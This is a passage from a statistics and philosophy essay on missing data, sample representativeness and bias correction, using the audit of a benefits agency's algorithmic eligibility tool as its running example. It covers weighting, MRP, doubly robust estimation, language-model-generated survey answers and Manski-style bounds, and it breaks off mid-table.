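Statisticians have proved a precise version of the sceptic's point. In 1976 Donald Rubin distinguished three ways in which values can go missing, which Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, summarise. Values are missing completely at random if missingness has nothing to do with the outcome. They are missing at random if missingness depends on what the analyst has recorded but not, beyond that, on the missing values themselves. If it does depend on the missing values, they are missing not at random. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, write the middle condition as

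Pr(R = 1 | observed values, missing values) = Pr(R = 1 | observed values)

where R is 1 for a recorded value and 0 for a missing one. The name is misleading, because the condition allows older applicants to reply more often than younger ones. It requires only that among applicants of the same age, those with a wrongful rejection are as likely to reply as those without.

Suppose the agency writes to 1,000 members of group B whom the tool rejected. Of the 600 who reply, 180 turn out to be eligible, so the tool was wrong about 30% of those who replied. The other 400 do not reply. Here are three explanations of what happened.

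| Explanation | Wrongly rejected people who reply | Rightly rejected people who reply | Wrongful rejections among the 400 silent | Wrongful rejections among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is unrelated to the outcome | 60% | 60% | 120 | 300 |
| Wrongly rejected people give up | 45% | 70% | 220 | 400 |
| Wrongly rejected people are keen to reply | 90% | 52.5% | 20 | 200 |

Every row predicts exactly what the agency saw, with 180 replies from wrongly rejected people, 420 from rightly rejected people and 400 people who did not reply. No statistical test on these records can favour one row over another, and writing to a million people would not help.

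Molenberghs and colleagues proved that an analyst can always find such a rival. They start with any model in which the missing values affect missingness, fit it to the data, and separate its predictions about recorded values from its predictions about missing ones. Only the predictions about recorded values can be checked against the data, so replacing the others with what "missing at random" would imply leaves the fit unchanged. In the table, this replacement turns the explanation that people give up into the explanation that silence is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians do test "missing at random" against a particular alternative, but the results hold only if that alternative is correct.

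Recording more about each person does not settle the matter. Suppose the database shows that 36% of the 1,000 people have irregular earnings. Among those who replied, the figure is 60% for the wrongly rejected and 20% for the others. An analyst who assumes that outcomes are missing at random, given earnings, works out the rate of wrongful rejection among repliers with each type of earnings, applies it to everyone with those earnings, and gets about 315 wrongful rejections. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, show how to solve such a problem under a different assumption, in which replying depends on the outcome but not separately on earnings. The share of wrongful rejections, x, must then satisfy

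0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.36

which gives x = 40%, or 400 people. Both analysts fit the records perfectly, and they disagree by 85 people.

The data can refute some assumptions about missingness. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) considers two yes-or-no variables, each missing for some people. Such records contain eight proportions that can vary freely, but the models in the paper have only seven adjustable parameters, so some patterns in the records would contradict them. But even when a model passes such a test, other models fit the data equally well. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) finds the same limit for a condition meant to go beyond "missing at random". Its test fills the gaps with draws from a model and compares the completed data with what the model predicts. The test misses some violations of the condition, because another explanation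 that satisfies the condition would produce identical records.

### Benchmarks are estimates too

Analysts who cannot judge a sample from its own data usually compare it with a benchmark, such as a census count. However, a benchmark can also be wrong, and by different amounts for different groups. Using a follow-up survey, the US Census Bureau estimated that its 2020 census had undercounted Black residents by 3.3% and Hispanic residents by 5.0%, and had overcounted non-Hispanic white residents by 1.6%. Some people did not respond to the follow-up survey either, and the estimates depend on the assumption that people the census missed were no harder than others for the survey to find. Checking that assumption would require another source.

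How much a faulty benchmark matters depends on its use. Suppose a benchmark undercounts group B by 5%, and the agency uses it to weight the two groups' rates of wrongful rejection into an overall rate. Group B's share of the population falls from 20% to 19.2%, and the overall rate comes out at 10.96% instead of 11%. The disparity between the two groups' rates doesn't change. But if the agency divides group B's applicants by its residents to see whether eligible people are failing to apply, the result will be about 5% too high. An error in a benchmark can therefore be harmless, although the sceptic is right that every benchmark rests on assumptions.

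### What a small correlation costs

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a formula in 2018 for how far a sample's average is from the population's. For a population of N people, of whom n are in the data, let Y be the quantity of interest and let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. The sample average is the population average of R × Y divided by the population average of R, which is n/N. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by n/N. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √[(n/N)(1 − n/N)]. Putting these together gives

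error = ρ × √[(N − n)/n] × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of Y across the population. Meng called ρ, the correlation between being in the data and the quantity being measured, the data defect correlation. The formula is an identity, true of any sample whose recorded values are correct. With a lottery and full response, ρ varies by chance around zero. If people select themselves, nothing keeps it near zero.

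Suppose 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 eligible applicants answer an online questionnaire, and ρ for wrongful rejection is −0.02. The overall rate is 11%, so σ is √(0.11 × 0.89), or 0.313, and the error is

−0.02 × √(95,000/5,000) × 0.313 = −0.027

The questionnaire will therefore show a rate of about 8.3%, which is 2.7 points too low. A random sample of the same size would have a standard error of 0.43 points, so this error is about six times what chance would typically produce. The 5,000 answers give an estimate about as accurate as 130 randomly chosen ones would, according to Craiu and colleagues' formula for effective sample size.

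Even a correlation of −0.02 can hide most of a disparity. It arises if 5.2% of the people whom the tool accepted answer the questionnaire but only 3.8% of those it wrongly rejected do, a difference that would be hard to notice. If group B alone had this correlation, and 5% of each group answered, group B's rate would appear as 11.9% instead of 15%, and the gap with group A would appear as 1.9 points instead of 5.

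The error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size is roughly ρ × √N, which depends on the population size N but not on the sample size. For a given correlation, the bias therefore grows relative to the margin of error as the population grows. In a population of 10 million, a correlation of −0.02 produces an error about 63 times the standard error. Craiu and colleagues report Meng's calculation for surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, where ρ for voting for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, responses from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, were no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 who all answered truthfully.

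### The US vaccination surveys

Researchers can seldom calculate ρ, because doing so requires the true average, which is what the sample is meant to estimate. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was a rare exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of doses from state and local offices. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

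| Survey | Typical size | How it reached people | Overestimate in May 2021 | Range if the CDC count was up to 5% out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households | 14 points | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel from a random sample of postal addresses, with tablets for some people offline | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 |

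The smallest survey did best, with 95% intervals that contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The two large surveys had narrow intervals that almost always missed it. In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size for estimating vaccination was below 10. Size did not cause these errors, however, and two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the benchmark.

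All three surveys began with some form of random selection, so random selection at one stage was not enough to make the large ones accurate. The Household Pulse could contact only the roughly 81% of addresses for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or an email address, and many of the people it contacted didn't answer. Its results also support the sceptic's warning about matching. After weighting, its respondents matched the adult population on education and race, yet it still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political loyalties, which the survey did not ask about, and rural residence, which it did not weight for within states, may have played a part.

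The benchmark was uncertain too. The CDC kept revising its past counts as late reports arrived, so Bradley and colleagues recalculated their results assuming the CDC's figures were off by 5% or 10%. If the figures were off by 5%, both large surveys would still be badly wrong, but most of the Axios–Ipsos error could come from the benchmark. Researchers can therefore use an uncertain benchmark to identify a bad survey, but they may not be able to tell how accurate a good one is.

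Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to an earlier version of the paper on behalf of the Facebook survey. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to spot local outbreaks and follow trends. The survey ranked the states poorly in late March, when vaccination rates were all low and close together, but by early May its state estimates had reached a rank correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. Even in March, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did, and by the summer, 15,000 to 20,000.

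They also showed that ρ can grow when nothing about the survey has changed. Suppose half of all adults are keen on vaccination, and the rest are half as likely to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the keen half have had a dose, the true rate is 15% and the survey shows 18%. When 80% of the keen half have had a dose, the true rate is 60% and the survey shows 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, although nobody's willingness to answer has changed.

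The example supports both sides. The survey correctly shows vaccination rising, but by 54 points when the true rise is 45. Bradley and colleagues had complained that the two large surveys exaggerated the pace of the campaign. A fairness audit is in some ways more like ranking the states than estimating a national rate, because a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out when the groups are compared. But Reinhart and Tibshirani found that the survey's bias differed between states, and it could also differ between groups.

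They also object that Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, which includes misreporting as well as selection. If an intimidating interviewer made everyone in a perfect random sample claim to be vaccinated, the calculation would produce a large ρ with no selection bias. The surveys' questions differed. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine and let them answer that they had received it themselves, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Nobody tested the wordings against each other on the same population, so it is uncertain how much of the error came from selection.

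### Ways round the circle

The sceptic's case is weaker when it rests on response rates alone. In a 2008 review of 59 studies, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found that a survey's nonresponse rate was a poor guide to the bias in its estimates. Meng's identity explains why, since the error is zero whenever ρ is zero, however few people reply. In all three explanations of the agency's 400 missing replies, the response rate is 60%, but the repliers' figure of 30% is right in one and 10 points out in the others. The response rate alone therefore cannot show whether an estimate is accurate.

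The agency can also use double sampling, which Mohan and Pearl mention, and track down a random sample of the people who did not respond. Suppose caseworkers visit 40 of the 400, reach all of them, and find that the tool wrongly rejected 22. They would expect about 12 if silence were unrelated to the outcome, and two if wrongly rejected people were keen to reply. The visits make both explanations very hard to believe, without the agency having to review the other 360. The reasoning would become circular again only if the caseworkers failed to find some of the 40.

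Steel's own way out of the circle also requires less knowledge of the target, because it compares two populations only at the stages of a causal process where they are likely to differ, or at later stages through which any difference must pass. His example was a mould toxin that causes cancer in laboratory animals, and the question was whether human metabolism turns it into something equally harmful. Khosrowi doubts that this helps with predictions about policies that have not yet begun, because neither the policy nor its effects exist yet in the target population. The agency likewise cannot yet examine next year's applicants.

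Background knowledge can sometimes replace a check of whether a sample is representative. The philosopher John Norton argues that facts about a particular subject, not general rules of logic, justify treating a sample as representative. In his example, which Peden describes in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, chemists can infer the melting point of all bismuth from one sample because they know that chemical elements generally have a single melting point. They could not if they knew that bismuth, like carbon, came in several forms. Peden adds that such inferences are usually reliable for elements, but that inferring everyone's psychology from one person's is unreliable.

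The agency has knowledge of both kinds. Its tool applies the same rules to every file, so if a review shows that the tool misreads a certain type of payslip, the agency can be confident that it misreads every payslip of that type, however the first one was found. This establishes that a fault exists, but the size of the disparity depends on how many people in each group have such payslips. The agency knows much less about whether wrongly rejected people answer letters, which is a question of psychology.

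In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) recommends starting with a hypothesis about the population and looking for evidence against each rival explanation, instead of asking whether a sample carries over to the population. In the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer, one rival explanation was that people genetically prone to the disease were also more likely to smoke. Researchers could dismiss it without randomly assigning anyone to smoke, because smokers' extra risk was far greater than genetic differences could explain. The agency would find this reasoning harder to apply to a gap of 5 points, which a modest difference in who replies could produce.

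People often know from other sources who is missing from a sample. In *Who Is Missing From the Data?*, Ball describes his work in the 1990s for South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which collected statements about political violence. Leaders of the Inkatha Freedom Party, one side in a conflict that killed more than 18,000 people, discouraged their supporters from taking part. The Commission knew this and warned that people who gave no statement could not receive compensation. Party members came forward in large numbers in the Commission's last weeks, and eventually gave more than 8,000 statements, over a third of the total. Ball still wonders about smaller parties that never encouraged their members to testify, because the Commission could not rule out other gaps by knowing about this one.

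Overlapping lists can be used to estimate how many people are missing, including those who appear on no list. Suppose the agency's database holds 19,000 eligible members of group B, and an advice charity has a separate list of 400, of whom 380 are also in the database. If the charity's clients are as likely as anyone else to be in the database, the database covers 95% of the group, and the whole group numbers 19,000/0.95, or 20,000. The Census Bureau's follow-up survey uses the same principle. The method's weakness is that it assumes being on one list has no bearing on being on the other. Suppose the true total is 20,000, but people missing from the database are twice as likely as others to go to the charity. The agency would then expect 420 clients, with 380 in the database, and would estimate a total of 21,000, which doubles the number of missing people from 1,000 to 2,000. If they were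 half as likely, it would estimate 19,500 and count only 500 of the missing people. The method also gives only the number of missing people, so the agency would still have to find out how the tool had treated them.

Some philosophers deny that anyone has to break the circle. Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity*, argues that Steel's demand is misplaced for predictions, because philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when a prediction about another population is good. In the agency's case, the adjusted estimate follows if values are missing at random given earnings. This inference is valid, but the agency still needs to know whether values are missing at random given earnings, and the account cannot establish that.

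### Does the argument defeat knowledge or only proof?

The sceptical argument is right that a sample cannot be proved representative. As long as some outcomes are missing, an analyst can construct an explanation that fits every record and gives a different rate for the population. The argument also undermines the stated error rate of an ordinary confidence interval whenever people can choose whether to respond.

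Even if no sample can be shown to be representative, someone might still know something about the population. If knowledge required ruling out every rival explanation, the agency would not know the rate of wrongful rejection even after reviewing every file, since its caseworkers might all share the same mistaken view of who is eligible. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, treats the circle as a matter of degree and requires only that confidence in a conclusion exceed a threshold that depends on the stakes. Reiss likewise distinguishes proof from strong, moderate and weak warrant, according to how many of the important rival explanations the evidence has excluded.

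By these standards, the argument defeats some claims to knowledge but not others. An agency whose only evidence is that its respondents match the census on age and race doesn't know how often its tool wrongly rejects people, because the Household Pulse survey had that kind of match and was wrong by more than 10 points. But an agency that drew its cases at random, visited a random sample of the people who didn't reply, and found the rule that causes the errors may know that the tool treats group B worse, even if it cannot say by exactly how much.

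## The view that statistical adjustment can repair a sample

Many working statisticians accept that they cannot prove that a sample is representative but adjust it anyway. They have little choice, because almost every sample of people is incomplete. Pew Research Center (2026) recruits its American Trends Panel by random selection, and 86% of the members it sampled in June 2026 answered that month's survey. But once Pew counts the people who declined to join the panel or later left it, the response rate is 3%. Anyone who uses such a panel has to make assumptions about the other 97%.

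The case for adjustment is that a skewed sample can still be informative if the analyst knows how it is skewed. If city dwellers are four times as likely as country people to answer the benefits agency's letters, the agency can count each city dweller's answer a quarter as much as a country person's. This approach uses a model to supplement or replace random selection. The model is a set of assumptions about who replies, how outcomes vary between kinds of people, or both.

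### Weighting and post-stratification

Suppose half of the eligible applicants in group B live in rural areas, where the tool wrongly rejects 20%, and half in urban areas, where it wrongly rejects 10%. The true rate is 15%. The agency surveys the group and 80% of the people who reply are urban, but within each area the repliers are typical. The raw estimate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The agency knows from its database that the split should be even. It gives each respondent a weight equal to their area's share of the population divided by its share of the respondents, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rural people and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for urban people. The weighted estimate is

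0.2 × 2.5 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% = 15%

The gap from group A's 10% rate grows from 2 percentage points to the correct 5. The agency loses some precision, because a few rural replies now have large weights. With 500 replies, its estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 280.

Weights like these estimate how unlikely each person was to end up in the data. When many characteristics matter, statisticians often estimate those chances with a regression. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure for opt-in samples. The analyst pools the opt-in sample with a random sample of the same population, estimates how the chance of being in the opt-in sample depends on characteristics such as age and sex, and weights each volunteer by the inverse of that chance. This fails for any kind of person who never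 volunteers, because the opt-in sample contains no such people to weight.

Analysts often know the population totals for each characteristic but not for combinations of them. They can use raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches each total. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, note that raking can leave errors in the combinations. Suppose group B is split equally among older rural, younger rural, older urban and younger urban applicants, and the tool wrongly rejects 30% of the younger rural applicants and 10% of everyone else. The overall rate is again 15%. If the respondents are 40% older rural, 10% younger rural, 10% older urban and 40% younger urban, they already match the population on age and on area, so raking changes nothing and the estimate stays at 12%.

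Post-stratification solves this by working with the combinations, or cells. The analyst estimates the rate in each cell and averages the rates using the cells' true shares of the population:

estimated rate = Σ (cell's population share × rate in cell)

With four cells of 25% each, this gives 15%. The analyst needs the population count for every cell and must assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that the people who replied are typical of their cell.

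### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Finer cells make that assumption more believable but leave fewer people in each. Kawano and colleagues divided Californians by area, age, race and sex into 11,240 cells. Even an opt-in sample of 74,000 people averages fewer than seven per cell.

Political scientists estimating opinion in small areas usually deal with this through multilevel regression with post-stratification, which *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes in two steps. First, the analyst fits a regression that predicts the outcome from people's characteristics and area. The regression is multilevel, so its estimates for areas or groups with little data draw partly on data from the rest. Second, the analyst multiplies the predicted rate for each cell, or combination of characteristics and area, by the cell's share of the population and adds up the results.

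For a cell with no respondents, the estimate is the model's prediction. The method therefore assumes, as post-stratification does not, that cells with little data follow the pattern of the others. Like post-stratification, it needs a full table of cell counts, which a census may not publish for every combination of characteristics. An auditor should avoid pooling the two groups being compared, because pooling pulls their estimated rates together and makes the disparity look smaller.

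### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting relies on a model of who replies, while multilevel regression relies on a model of the outcome. A doubly robust estimate uses both and needs only one of them to be right. The analyst predicts the outcome for everyone in the population, averages the predictions, and then adds a correction based on how wrong the predictions were for the people who replied:

estimate = average prediction + weighted average of (actual − predicted) among respondents

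In the earlier example with two areas, 80% of the respondents are urban. The wrong outcome model predicts 12% for everybody, and the wrong response model gives everybody the same weight.

| Outcome model | Response model | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Wrong | Right | 12% | +3 points | 15% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 0 | 12% |

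If the predictions are right, the errors average zero in each area, so the weights don't matter. Suppose instead that the predictions are 8 points too low for rural respondents and 2 points too high for urban ones. If the right weights count the two areas equally, using them raises the estimate by 3 points.

Hou and Wang derive the remaining bias as the average of the product of the two models' errors. Two mediocre models can therefore do better together than either does alone. If each model alone removes half of the 3-point error, the combined estimate is 14.25%, with a quarter of the error left.

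The name can suggest more protection than the method gives. Both models use only recorded characteristics, so the method still requires outcomes to be missing at random.

### When the outcome affects who replies

Now suppose that in both areas, as in the earlier example of applicants who gave up on the agency, wrongly rejected people are half as likely to reply as the others. The rate among repliers is then 10/90, or 11.1%, in rural areas and 5/95, or 5.3%, in urban areas. The agency can weight the two areas perfectly and still get

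0.5 × 11.1% + 0.5 × 5.3% = 8.2%

Group B again seems to fare better than group A. Post-stratification gives the same result, and so does a doubly robust estimate, because its outcome model is fitted to the rates among the people who replied.

In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) found the same contrast in simulations of doubly robust estimation. When nonresponse depended only on recorded characteristics, the bias was small if either model was right, although in some conditions the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When nonresponse depended on the outcome, the intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of trials.

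Kawano and colleagues tested intermediate cases. They treated 1.48 million California census-survey records as a complete population and estimated public health coverage in 281 areas. Each trial used a random sample of about 7,300 people and an opt-in sample about ten times as large. Whether someone volunteered depended largely on income, which the adjustments did not use. They set the opt-in bias at three levels to imitate the best, average and worst errors that earlier researchers had found in real opt-in surveys. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of the area estimates, in percentage points.

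| Method | Opt-in sample 3 points out | 6 points out | 19 points out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to the random sample alone | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification, opt-in sample alone | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Both samples, weighted by age, race and sex | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Both samples, weighted by the outcome as well | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Both samples, with opt-in data discounted if it disagrees | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

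With a good opt-in sample, ordinary adjustment beats the small random sample. With an average one it barely helps, and with a bad one it does far worse than using no volunteers at all. An analyst who has only the opt-in sample can't tell which kind it is.

The last two methods work because the random sample also recorded the outcome. The analyst can then see how volunteering varies with the outcome and adjust the weights for it, or can give the volunteers less weight the more the two samples disagree. The agency therefore has reason to review a few hundred randomly chosen files even if it has thousands of volunteered cases. The random sample must be nearly complete, as it was in the simulation, or its nonresponse will distort the correction.

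Weighting also assumes that respondents are who they say they are. In an open online survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024, 18% agreed with at least one of four statements that are true of almost nobody, such as having visited the International Space Station. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that people who identified as Hispanic were 22 points more likely to fail these questions than non-Hispanic white respondents. Mercer attributes this gap to insincere respondents, many of whom probably falsely claim to be Hispanic. If such a group is underrepresented in the sample, weighting increases the influence of its false answers.

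The survey company SSRS therefore tries to remove bogus answers before weighting, which it thinks cannot correct them. It trains an algorithm on a parallel random sample to recognise normal patterns of answers. In one survey this cut the share of volunteers claiming an implausible combination of benefits from about 7% to 3%. Mercer found that keeping only people who could be matched to a voter file made matters slightly worse, because it mostly removed honest people who would not give their names.

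### Corrections from past errors

An analyst who knows how far a method missed last time can subtract the same error this time. Elections are a good test because the true result becomes known. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 Americans. The poll drew people from a census survey of US adults and, for each, interviewed the most similar available member of an online panel.

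The matching did not remove the political skew. Among likely voters, the data defect correlation for voting for Donald Trump was about −0.0030, compared with Meng's figure of −0.0045 for 2016. Among all respondents it was −0.0044. At that level, the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state except West Virginia, where it was 27. The 4,222 interviews in Texas gave an estimate only as accurate as 19 random interviews would. The study had 2,503 respondents in Pennsylvania and would have needed about 130,000 for an effective sample size of 1,000.

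To see what a pollster could have done before the election, Chooi put the correlation from the 2016 study into Meng's identity, estimated the number of voters from 2016 turnout, and subtracted the implied error from each state's figure. In Pennsylvania, a correlation of −0.0045 adds about 12 points to Trump's share. Across the states, the correction cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5.

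Selection does not explain all of those 13 points, because the raw shares are percentages of all respondents, including the roughly 13% who named another candidate, were unsure or did not intend to vote. Counting only likely voters reduced the typical error to 11 points, but Trump's share was still consistently too low, even when Chooi assigned every "not sure" answer to Trump.

The correction worked because the correlation had barely changed in eight years. Chooi warns that it could shift, especially if the study changes its sampling. Trump was also on the ballot in both elections. One successful test on an election whose result is already known is encouraging, but it does not show that the next correction will work.

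The agency could make a similar correction. Suppose that last year caseworkers visited people who had not replied and found that wrongly rejected people were half as likely to reply as others. This year the agency could count every wrongly rejected respondent twice before weighting the areas, which would raise the estimate from 8.2% to the true 15%. But if a friendlier letter has since made wrongly rejected people three-quarters as likely to reply as others, the uncorrected estimate would be 11.7% and the corrected one 20.8%, which is further from the true rate.

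A past error is a good guide to the current one when the same procedure produced both, the error has stayed stable over several rounds, and nothing has happened that would change who replies. The same test applies to weighting and regression methods. If an agency's weighted estimates had come close to the truth in five earlier audits, it would have some reason to trust the sixth estimate, even though it could not directly check the assumption behind the weighting.

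However, the record must cover the same outcome and the same groups. In Chooi's data, the same raw sample was typically off by 5 points for Kamala Harris and 13 for Trump. Likewise, a correction the agency learned from group A could create or hide a disparity if people in group B have different reasons for not replying.

### Adjusting people's ratings of AI systems

Companies that build generative AI systems face a similar problem when they ask people to rate the systems' answers, because the raters may differ from the eventual users. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models in pairs. They fitted a multilevel model that adjusted for raters' age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to census figures.

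Age affected the rankings most. A language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A ranking based mainly on young raters could therefore mislead a company with older customers.

Petrova and colleagues add the three adjustments together, so they need only the separate totals for age, ethnicity and politics. They therefore assume that age has the same effect whatever a person's ethnicity or politics. Like raking, this method could miss a pattern confined to one combination of these traits. They also did not adjust for education or income, which may affect both who signs up to rate AI systems and what those people like.

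Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) correct for a skewed sample of raters and for raters who drop out. They ask a language model to rate each answer as a person with given characteristics would, and use these "persona" ratings to help predict human ones. In a test that used real people's safety ratings and simulated the skew, their 95% intervals contained the true average 86% of the time. Intervals from the best competing method contained it 40% of the time, and those from a plain average of the ratings never did.

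Their method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations. This assumption might fail if, for example, paid raters have become used to offensive material that would upset ordinary users of the same age and sex.

Developers also use ratings to train AI systems. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared two ways of making training ratings reflect the public. One uses only the ratings of a balanced panel, chosen by the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. The other keeps all the ratings and weights each rater by their chance of selection in that lottery. They concluded that balancing the raters when collecting preferences works better than correcting for imbalance afterwards.

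### Answers generated by language models

Some companies go further and replace missing people with a language model. In this practice, known as silicon sampling, they describe a person to the model, ask how that person would answer, and repeat this for thousands of invented respondents. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* reports that the news site Axios had to amend a story that presented silicon sampling results from the company Aaru as the views of American adults.

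Pew Research Center does not use the practice in its reports. In its *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, says that generated answers tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement. Kennedy thinks the imitation may improve but maintains that the point of polling is to ask real people. That objection concerns giving the public a voice, so it matters less to an audit of wrongful rejections. The agency's more practical objection is that, without the evidence in the file, a language model cannot determine whether a caseworker would find a particular rejection wrong.

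Generated answers can also look accurate overall while hiding a disparity. In Hou and Wang's example, the true rates in two equal-sized groups are 30% and 70%, and a language model gives 50% for both, so the overall rate is exactly right but the 40-point gap is missing. Generating more answers only increases false confidence. If the true rate is 45% and the language model's is 50%, a 95% interval contains the true rate 81% of the time with 100 generated answers, but only 11% of the time with 1,000.

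Weighting does not repair wrong answers either. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, found that generated answers did worse when weighted by the importance of each group than when all groups were treated equally, partly because errors were larger for the groups with more weight.

The more defensible proposals use generated answers as predictions and correct them with real ones, as in doubly robust estimation. If the real answers come from a random sample with full response, the correction removes the bias however poor the predictions are, and good predictions make the estimate more precise. In an illustration by Hou and Wang, predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with real answers, and combining 100 real answers with predictions for 900 other people gives about the same precision as 148 real answers alone.

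Tests on actual surveys have shown smaller gains. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found that generated answers alone had biases of 24% to 86%. Correcting these with human answers reduced the bias to below 5%, but increased the effective sample size by 14% at most. They also found that a researcher with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for correction rather than for training the language model.

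A correction for the whole population can make some groups' estimates worse. Tigre and Souto cite a result from Krsteski and colleagues in which the overall correction reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white people by 45% but increased it for women by 59%. Anyone measuring a disparity therefore needs enough real answers from each group to correct the groups separately.

Statisticians already handle gaps in otherwise complete questionnaires with multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and uses the variation between the results to measure the added uncertainty. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) compared this method with language models on more than 5 million filled-in answers. The best language-model method matched the standard ones but used hundreds to thousands of times as much computing.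 When the chance that an answer was missing depended on the answer itself, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, compared with 89% for the best language model.

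## The view that only a range of values can be known

All the repairs in the previous section depend on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody recorded. The economist Charles Manski, who has worked on this problem since the late 1980s, recommends that analysts first report what they can conclude from the data without such assumptions, even if that is only a range of values. They can then show how much each added assumption narrows the range. Economists call this approach partial identification.

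The benefits agency wrote to 1,000 rejected members of group B. Of those who replied, 180 were eligible, and 400 never replied. Without assumptions about those 400, the agency can conclude only that it wrongly rejected between 180 people (if none of the 400 was eligible) and 580 (if all of them were).

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the rate of wrongful rejection is m among the cases an auditor has reviewed, and a share u of the group's cases is missing. If the rate among the missing cases is q, the group's true rate is

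(1 − u) × m + u × q

Suppose a share u of cases is missing, and the rate is m among the observed cases and q among the missing ones. The auditor doesn't know q, but it must lie between 0 and 100%, so the true rate lies between (1 − u) × m and (1 − u) × m + u. The width of this range is u, so it depends only on the share of cases missing. Dominitz and Manski derive these worst-case bounds for a poll in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024).

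The lowest possible value for the gap between groups A and B is B's lower bound minus A's upper bound, and the highest is B's upper bound minus A's lower bound. The range for the gap is therefore as wide as the two groups' missing shares added together.

Suppose an outside auditor samples 1,000 people from each group, all known to be eligible, and asks them for the tool's decision letter. Some never send it, so the auditor cannot review their cases. Among the reviewed cases, the rates are 10% in group A and 15% in group B.

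| Missing in each group | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% to 37% | 10.5% to 40.5% | −26.5 to 33.5 |
| 10% | 9% to 19% | 13.5% to 23.5% | −5.5 to 14.5 |
| 2% | 9.8% to 11.8% | 14.7% to 16.7% | 2.9 to 6.9 |

With 30% missing, the auditor cannot tell which group the tool treats worse. If u is the share missing, the lower end of the range, in points, is 5 × (1 − u) − 100 × u, which is above zero only if u is less than 5/105, or about 4.8%. Few surveys of the public have a missing share close to that low.

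Reporting bounds would have prevented one earlier mistake, in which group B appeared to fare better than group A because half of its wrongly rejected members ignored the agency's letters. In that example 7.5% of group B's cases were missing, so the bounds on its rate run from 7.5% to 15%, with the true rate at the top. Because this range includes group A's rate of 10%, an auditor who reported it would not have claimed that group B fared better.

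These calculations leave out sampling error, which widens the range at both ends. With 1,000 people per group and 2% missing, each end has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Adding the usual 95% margin turns a range of 2.9 to 6.9 points into one of −0.1 to 9.9, which just includes zero. A sample of 2,000 per group would raise the lower end to 0.8. With 30% missing, though, even a million people per group would leave the range at −26.5 to 33.5.

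### What each assumption buys

An auditor who knows something about the missing people can narrow the range. The table shows the effect of several assumptions when 30% of each group's cases are missing, again without sampling error.

| Assumption about the missing cases | Gap, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −26.5 to 33.5 |
| Their rate is at least as high as that of reviewed cases in the same group | −22 to 30.5 |
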